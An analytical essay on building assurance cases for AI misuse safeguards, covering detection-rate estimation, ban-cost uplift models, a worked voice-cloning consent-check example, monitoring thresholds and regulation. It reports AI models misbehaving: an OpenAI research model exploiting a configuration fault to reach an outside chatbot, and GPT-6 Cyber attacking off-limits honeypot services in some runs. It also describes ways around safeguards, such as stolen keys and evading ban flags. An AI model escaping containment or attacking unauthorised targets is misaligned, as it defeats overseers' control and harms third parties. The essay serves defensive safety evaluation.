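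Checking all the traffic is better than checking a sample if the checker is reliable. The Next Web doesn't report any human review of conversations that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, which Anthropic would need to estimate how many harmful ones the model missed. The 30 random conversations also give limited assurance, because even if none of them was harmful, up to about a tenth of the 378 red-teaming conversations could have been.

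### Two independent lists

Providers can also compare their findings with those of outsiders. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose a provider finds 200 scam accounts through its own systems. Over the same period, banks and messaging companies independently identify 50 scam accounts on its service, and 20 of these are also on the provider's list. The provider has therefore found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all scam accounts, the provider has found about 40% of the total, which must be about

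200 × 50 / 20 = 500

Together, the two lists contain 230 different accounts, so about 270 are on neither. This estimate is rough because the outsiders' list has only 50 accounts. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 26% to 55%, which puts the total between about 365 and 760 accounts.

Researchers have used the method to count hard-to-find people. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* describes work in three English cities that compared five sources, including arrest referrals, drug treatment reports and syringe exchange programmes. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied it to online crime by comparing two major collections of phishing site reports.

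The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an account more or less likely to be on the other. This is unlikely to hold for scammers. The provider's classifiers and the banks are both more likely to detect a careless scammer who sends the same crude message to thousands of people, and both may miss a careful one who varies the language, rotates accounts and targets victims too embarrassed to complain.

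The two lists then overlap because they contain the same careless people. If the 500 accounts in the example all belonged to careless scammers, and another 1,000 belonged to careful ones whom neither side finds, the lists would still contain 200 and 50 accounts, with 20 in common. The formula would still give a total of 500, so the provider would believe it was finding 40% of scam accounts when it was finding 200 out of 1,500, or 13%.

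Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that when some people are easier to find than others, those on one list are more likely to be on the other. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* gives the example of severe or chronic cases, which doctors are more likely to report. The estimated total is then too low, so the official register looks more complete than it is.

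Some errors instead make the estimated total too high and the detection rate too low. If the provider closes accounts so quickly that they never reach a victim, outsiders will rarely see the ones it found, and the overlap will be too small. Poor matching also shrinks the overlap, for example when a bank knows a scammer's phone number but the provider knows only an email address. If investigators failed to match five of the 20 shared accounts, the estimated total would rise from 500 to about 667 and the detection rate would fall to 30%. The two sides also have to compile their lists before exchanging tips, because otherwise the overlap would partly reflect what they had told each other.

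With only two lists, researchers cannot test whether the lists are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), which examines estimates of the number of victims of modern slavery, notes that additional lists cover more of the population and let researchers estimate some of the relationships between lists. An AI provider could use its own detections, reports from messaging companies and complaints to the police. But adding lists will not reveal a group of scammers that avoids all three. For an assurance case, a provider should usually treat 40% as an optimistic figure for its detection rate.

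### Measuring a ban in hours

Clymer and colleagues avoid much of this counting by measuring how much work a ban creates for someone who wants to return. In their example safety case, a hypothetical developer's AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than an acceptable amount of expected harm.

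The developer first gives a red team a set of harmful requests and measures how long each tester takes to get useful answers. Its classifiers, refusals and other protections stay on during the test. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells the tester and adds a penalty to their time instead of closing the account. Frequent bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic.

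A separate ban evaluation measures the penalty a ban imposes. Another red team tries to get past the developer's identity checks and open new accounts, which shows how much effort each return takes. Some ways past the checks, such as using forged documents, are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much easier they would make it to return. Clymer and colleagues say the developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks.

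For example, a tester might spend 40 hours getting around the safeguards and incur four bans along the way. If the ban evaluation shows that opening a new account takes 6 hours of work, the total is

40 + 4 × 6 = 64 hours

The bans account for 24 of the 64 hours. If a reseller could restore access after half an hour of work, the bans would add only two hours, and the total would fall to 42. The estimate of six hours per ban therefore needs strong evidence, particularly about the illegal routes that the red team can't try.

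#### From hours to harm

A total of 64 hours could be enough to make someone give up, or it could be a minor nuisance in a project that lasts a year. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model estimates which. It begins with the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work with an unprotected assistant. Equation 4 then adjusts this for the time spent on safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

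Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the person makes, and *Q* is how many they would make per hour if the assistant had no safeguards. The project would therefore take *r/Q* hours without safeguards. *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests, including the time added for bans. The function *p_pre* gives the chance of success without safeguards, and *p_post* gives the chance with them.

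Suppose a would-be attacker needs 400 requests for a project, makes one an hour, and spends 64 hours in total evading the safeguards. Their chance of success after 464 hours is then the same as it would be after 400 hours without safeguards, so the safeguards stop only people who would work for 400 hours but not for 464. If 30 in 100 would-be attackers would work for 400 hours and 27 would work for 464, the safeguards would stop three of those 30.

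The model then calculates the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this equation, *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The integral averages the chance of success, *p(t)*, over the amounts of time, *t*, that people are willing to invest, where *f(t)* is how common each amount is. The developer calculates *R* once with the protected assistant and once with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, which is the harm that the assistant adds.

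Equation 2, which covers the case with no assistant, contains a mistake as printed. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, but Clymer and colleagues clearly mean the separate curve they define for people working without an assistant.

Because of this mistake, anyone who copied the formula could conclude that releasing an assistant prevents attacks when it adds to them. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and the average chance of success is 1% with no assistant, 5% with an unprotected one and 2% with a protected one. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year without an assistant and 0.4 with the protected one, so releasing the protected assistant adds 0.2 a year. The printed equation starts from 1.0, the expected number with the unprotected assistant, instead of 0.2, so the protected assistant would appear to prevent 0.6 successful attacks a year.

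Several of the model's inputs come from expert judgement, including the number of attempts and how long people would persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing cautious values throughout could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right for comparing safeguards, since the developer has to ask whether six hours per ban would change anyone's behaviour. The model is much less convincing as proof that annual harm is below a precise threshold.

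#### One month to respond

Safeguards can fail after release, so the developer keeps testing them. It promises that if it finds the risk is heading above the threshold, it will correct this within a month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating attempts that begin at different times, then introducing a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They say the one-month limit is arbitrary and that other threats may need a different one.

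The one-month response time starts when the developer identifies the problem. In this simulation, a developer that took the full month to respond would have about two months to notice that the safeguards had failed. Expecting it to notice that quickly may be optimistic, because the Russian group GTG-20006 may have had access to Claude for three months or longer. A provider relying on this argument would need evidence of how quickly it notices a new jailbreak and how quickly it can fix one.

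#### Harms that need few requests

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument relies on harm taking time. They define an attempt as more than two weeks of work, and say that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, because a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough. They leave this problem for future research.

Someone who needs 400 answers might lose four accounts and spend 24 hours replacing them, but someone who needs a single abusive image might get it after 20 minutes on their original account. In the second case, the victim is harmed before any ban, so the time needed to return after a ban, which the ban evaluation measures, makes no difference to them.

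The model also excludes organised groups by design, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant can't add serious risk by helping anyone other than novices. That argument may be reasonable for some biological threats, but it would fit cyberattacks poorly, because groups with spare accounts and stolen keys are among the main offenders.

### What real offenders reveal

Enforcement provides evidence about people who are trying to cause harm. They choose their own targets and may break the law to reach them, whereas a red team has a budget, a deadline and a set of requests that experts chose.

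Threat reports can provide evidence about stolen keys that a developer's own tests cannot. A developer cannot ask its red team to rob another company to measure how quickly a banned user could return, but Anthropic's investigators saw criminals do something very similar. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's AI key, and also used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys. If a developer had estimated that an offender would need six hours of work to return after each ban, it would have reason to lower that estimate for organised criminals.

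Offenders also combine activities in ways that a test plan might not cover. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, no more than many medium-risk actors, but Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100. The group had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack and decided what to do next with little human involvement. ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of system, so a red team that worked through the catalogue could have tested all 30 techniques separately without testing an agent that linked them.

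Another attacker abused bug bounty programmes, which companies use to find their own weaknesses. While breaking into companies and extorting them, this person claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims. The attacker also appeared to search bounty submissions for information about targets. If the claim is true, a company that assumed its bug bounty reports came from friendly testers would have been wrong about at least one.

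Some routes to a model lie outside the product that the red team tests, so even perfect tests of the public API could miss them. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key for work they had not been assigned. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests.

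In an assurance case, such discoveries serve mainly as defeaters. One person using a stolen key disproves the claim that only verified customers can reach a model. Even many such cases would not show how common the practice is, because the provider would not know how many it had missed. Fixing the route that investigators found also does not fully restore the provider's earlier confidence. After finding the eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards, Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

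## How locks and bans work together in one assurance case

Suppose a third speech provider combines the two approaches, much as OpenAI does. Any customer can use its preset voices. Only approved customers can create custom voices, and for each voice they must upload a sample and a recording of the speaker reading a set consent sentence. A classifier, the consent check, compares the two recordings and refuses the request if the voices don't match. Investigators look for approved customers who use custom voices for fraud, and close the accounts of any they find.

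The provider wants to show that fraud committed with its custom voices costs victims less than $500,000 a year. It can't rely on the approval rule alone, because some fraudsters will pass as honest businesses. It can't rely on bans alone either, because if every customer could clone voices, investigators would face far more fraudsters than they could catch in time.

### Three claims

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Defeaters |
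|---|---|---|---|
| Access: no unapproved account can create a custom voice | Server code, forbidden requests sent to every endpoint, a log of changes | Staff approve only genuine businesses, and the person using an account is its owner | An endpoint skips the check, or a thief uses an approved customer's key |
| Enforcement: approved accounts used for fraud last seven days on average, and their owners then need 60 days to regain access | Planted accounts, dated records of past cases, a red team that tries to regain approval | Planted fraudsters behave like real ones | Fraudsters hold spare approved accounts or buy access from a reseller |
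| Harm: losses stay below $500,000 a year | Tests of the consent check, complaints from victims, reports from banks | The number of fraudsters and their daily takings stay roughly constant | One call persuades a company to transfer $2 million |

If a thief steals an approved customer's key, the access claim remains true but becomes much less useful. One remedy is to add another lock. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved security customers, must by default come from approved networks. Under such a rule, a thief couldn't use a stolen key from their own computer and would have to send requests through the customer's network, which is harder and gives the customer a chance to notice.

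The enforcement claim needs a record of when each step happened. OpenAI published these times for an incident of its own in September 2026, when a research model exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. Most of the delay came after detection. If the speech provider kept the same record for every fraudulent account, it would know whether to spend money on better classifiers or on more reviewers.

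All three claims also depend on the safeguards staying switched on. Clymer and colleagues make this a separate claim in their example safety case. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological classifiers for eleven months, which is a good reason to treat it separately.

### How an abuser comes to need 167 accounts

Suppose the consent check accepts one in 1,000 fraudulent attempts. It flags half of fraudulent attempts as suspicious, while the rest look like ordinary bad recordings. The provider bans an account after three flags.

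An abuser collects a flag every two attempts on average, so an account lasts for about

3 / 0.5 = 6 attempts

Getting one cloned voice takes 1,000 attempts on average, which uses up about

1,000 / 6 ≈ 167 accounts

With only the consent check, a script could make those 1,000 attempts from one account, perhaps in an afternoon. With only bans, the abuser would succeed on the first attempt. With both, the abuser would have to win approval 167 times. If each approval takes six hours, that is about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

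The average describes one person who keeps trying new accounts until one works. Half of such people would succeed by their 116th account, and about six in 1,000 would succeed on their first. So 1,000 abusers who each tried only one account would still get about six cloned voices in total.

The calculation is also fragile because the table compares an invented price of $50 for an approved account with the $0.26 that sellers charged for a US phone verification.

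| Situation | Attempts per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $0.26 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 6 | 167 | $8,350 | $43 |
| The abuser learns to avoid most flags, so the check flags only 5% of attempts | 60 | 17 | $850 | $4 |
| The abuser makes two attempts on each account and moves on | 2 | 500 | $25,000 | $130 |

If approval is nearly free, 167 accounts cost less than a restaurant meal for two. In the last row, no account reaches three flags, so the provider bans nobody and its enforcement figures look misleadingly good.

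The abuser can keep trying only because the provider flags accounts rather than people. If the provider can link each flag to a person and refuses that person's later applications, the abuser gets about six attempts in total and has a 0.6% chance of ever succeeding. Otherwise, an abuser with enough time and money will eventually succeed. Linking accounts to people therefore helps more here than modestly improving the classifier. Halving the check's error rate would raise the number of accounts the abuser needs from 167 to 333, which at $0.26 each would cost another $43.

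The arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds of success. A fraudster could use another company's product to generate the consent sentence in the victim's voice, and the check would then compare two recordings that sound like the same person. If this worked half the time, the fraudster would need about two attempts, and the three-flag rule would do little to stop them. Somebody who can do this already has a cloning tool, so the provider adds only better quality or convenience. But the provider's figure of one in 1,000 was measured on mismatched recordings, so it would not apply to the people the provider most wants to stop.

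Banning accounts after three flags also works badly for large honest customers. An audiobook publisher might clone 500 narrators in a year, all with consent. If background noise caused the check to flag 1% of those attempts, the publisher would get five flags on average and have an 88% chance of at least three. An automatic ban would therefore remove most honest customers of this size. The provider could instead count flags as a share of attempts, or have a person listen to the recordings before closing the account.

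### Adding up the harm

Some fraudsters will get through the consent check, and others will take over approved accounts. Suppose 12 groups have found a way in by the start of the year, and each takes $1,000 from victims every day it has a custom voice.

If accounts last seven days and returning takes 60, each group has access for 7/67 of the year, or about 38 days. Total losses are then

12 × 365 × 7/67 × $1,000 ≈ $458,000

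This is below the $500,000 threshold, but not by much.

| Average life of an account | Time to return | Losses in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 60 days | $458,000 |
| 8 days | 60 days | $515,000 |
| 10 days | 60 days | $626,000 |
| 7 days | 2 days, through a reseller | $3.4 million |

The harm claim no longer holds if each ban comes even one day later, so the provider shouldn't rely on a point estimate. If tests with planted accounts suggest that accounts last between five and ten days on average, the provider should use ten, and the case then fails. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies similar caution to capabilities. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

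An average of $1,000 a day is also a poor guide to the harm done by a fraudster who imitates a finance director and gets $2 million from a single call. No provider could realistically ban the account fast enough to help that victim. A lock that delayed the first use of every new custom voice by two days could help, because investigators could examine the application and the recordings before anyone used the voice. Honest publishers would have to plan ahead, which most could probably tolerate for an audiobook but not for breaking news.

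### Between a lock and a ban

Closing an account is a drastic response to a suspicion, so the provider could instead remove the account's access to custom voices and leave the preset voices working, or move it to a speech model that is worse at imitation. In the example assurance case by Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead first to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban. In the most serious cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

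A milder response lets the provider act on weaker evidence. Suppose a fraudster would take another $7,000 if the provider did nothing. Banning an honest publisher by mistake would cost the publisher $200,000, whereas pausing its custom voices for two days would cost it $2,000. If *p* is the probability that the account is fraudulent, acting does more good than harm when

p × $7,000 > (1 − p) × cost to an honest customer

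A ban is justified only if *p* exceeds about 97%, while a pause is justified if *p* exceeds 22%, provided that investigators reach a decision within the two days. A provider that pauses first can therefore stop many frauds days before it could justify a ban.

The pause has to cover voices the account has already created, or the fraudster will go on using them. It also warns the fraudster that somebody has noticed, and may leave them free to run a different fraud with a preset voice. Pausing also makes ban statistics harder to interpret, because a provider that pauses early may report fewer bans while preventing more harm.

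Programmes for vetted cybersecurity users already have the access tiers that graded responses need. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for security professionals, all of which include the company's most capable models. Members are blocked less often, while the models open to everyone refuse most cyber work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for offensive-style work such as penetration testing. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers and that the rest would get it over the following weeks.

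With tiers like these, a provider that sees odd traffic from a penetration tester can move the account down a tier while it asks questions. A tester with a good explanation gets full access back within a few days, but an attacker loses the capability they needed and can't regain it by opening a new account, because new accounts start at the lowest tier.

In the Anthropic programme described in LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), vetted users accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. This trade is sensible because the provider relaxes its lock where enforcement works best, for customers whose names it knows, whose flags it can link to a person or company, and who have a lot to lose from a ban. Stolen credentials are the exception, which is why restricting a key to approved networks is so useful.

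OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets a researcher has authorised. It tests this with ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult task alongside easily hacked services that are off limits. The model attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in no runs when OpenAI added its deployment safety instructions. Calculating an upper bound on the attack rate with those instructions would require the number of runs.

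Those results cover only a model that strays from its instructions. No test of the model alone could cover a customer who lies about which systems it has permission to attack, so an assurance case has to rely on how OpenAI vets applicants and what its investigators notice afterwards to address that risk.

### When to reopen the case

The speech provider's case is valid only while its numbers remain accurate. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and the company must review it even if no accident has occurred.

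The speech provider could use these:

| What it watches | Trigger | Claim to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Custom voices created by accounts without approval | One | Access |
| Threat reports, complaints and news stories | One that describes a use the lock was supposed to prevent | Access, then harm |
| Fraudulent test recordings sent to the consent check, 1,000 a week | Five or more accepted in a week | Harm |
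| Average life of planted fraud accounts | More than seven days | Enforcement |
| Price of an approved account on resale markets | Less than $50 | Enforcement |
| Changes to the product | Any new speech model, endpoint or cloud partner | All three |

One counterexample disproves the access claim because the approval rule is an exact lock. The consent check is a probabilistic lock that the provider expects to fail once in 1,000 attempts, so a single failure is no reason for alarm. If the provider reopened the case whenever three test recordings got through in a week, it would have about four false alarms a year by chance, compared with about one every five years if the threshold were five. If the true failure rate rose to five in 1,000, that threshold of five would still give the provider a 56% chance of noticing in the first week and an 81% chance within two.

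The price of an account is worth watching because it can fall before any fraud appears. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that similarly tracks black-market prices and buys jailbreaks whenever they become affordable to a novice. They also suggest that developers rehearse their response before release. For instance, a speech provider could practise switching off a custom voice on a Saturday night and time how long it takes.

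A threat report should reopen the assurance case even when it presents the outcome as a success. If the provider announced that it had banned a gang for cloning voices on an unapproved account, the case's claim that only approved accounts can clone voices would be false. Someone outside the enforcement team should check each report against the assurance case, since investigators may not know what the company has claimed about its locks.

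OpenAI's response to its September incident is an example of a company reopening its argument. A research model had reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, investigated the fault and fixed it. OpenAI also added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞. A speech provider whose access claim failed could similarly suspend all new custom voices until it found the cause.

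### What laws and companies ask for

No current frontier AI law would require the speech provider's assurance case, because these laws deal with catastrophes. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both the California law and the EU code, and it covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The $3.4 million in fraud in one version of the speech case falls far short of that. But the rules differ in how close they come to requiring an assurance case.

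| Rule or commitment | What the company has to produce | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | A report on each model that justifies accepting its risks | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | State officials and the public |
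| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | State officials and the public |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An annual audit | An independent auditor |
| OpenAI's own process | Evidence for a safety review before each stage of a model's use | OpenAI's staff, overseen by a board committee |

The EU code comes closest. A company that signs it has to explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. An assurance case calls these conditions defeaters. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The code is less useful to those who build on the model, such as the audiobook publisher,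 because the full report goes to officials and they may see only a summary.

California's law requires developers to disclose their protocols for managing risk, as CIO Dive notes. A published protocol is better evidence than a usage policy, because it describes what the company will do rather than what customers must not do. But publishing a protocol doesn't establish that it works. The deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York don't establish this either, since they start only after something has gone badly wrong, and routine bans for fraud don't count as incidents of that kind.

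Illinois adds an outside auditor, but how much this helps will depend on what the auditor tests. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would miss a flaw in the design. For the speech provider, such an auditor might confirm that the company banned every account with three flags without checking whether banned users could get new ones for 26 cents.

OpenAI has gone further than the state laws in one respect, by adopting safety cases, though it began with training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Bans on customers are of little use during training, because the main worry then is what the model might do.

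OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the argument to public release. Both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before staff can use the model outside the research environment, and again before customers can. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These delays suggest that the review is more than a formality.

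After release, OpenAI relies on both locks and enforcement. 日本時事新聞 reports that classifiers block dangerous requests as they arrive, while AI agents and human reviewers later search for misuse across several accounts. OpenAI also counts its vetted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences as safeguards, because they narrow attackers' access to the strongest capabilities. To turn this into an assurance case like the speech provider's, OpenAI would have to state how long accounts that break the rules stay active before they are banned, and how long their owners then stay off the service.

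Those figures matter most for influence operations. OpenAI writes in its framework that monitoring after release may deal with such harms better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable because the requests look so ordinary, but it means the argument for accepting the risk depends almost entirely on enforcement.

Outside assessors could help supply the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring independently. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with that kind of access could run a planted-account test and publish the result.
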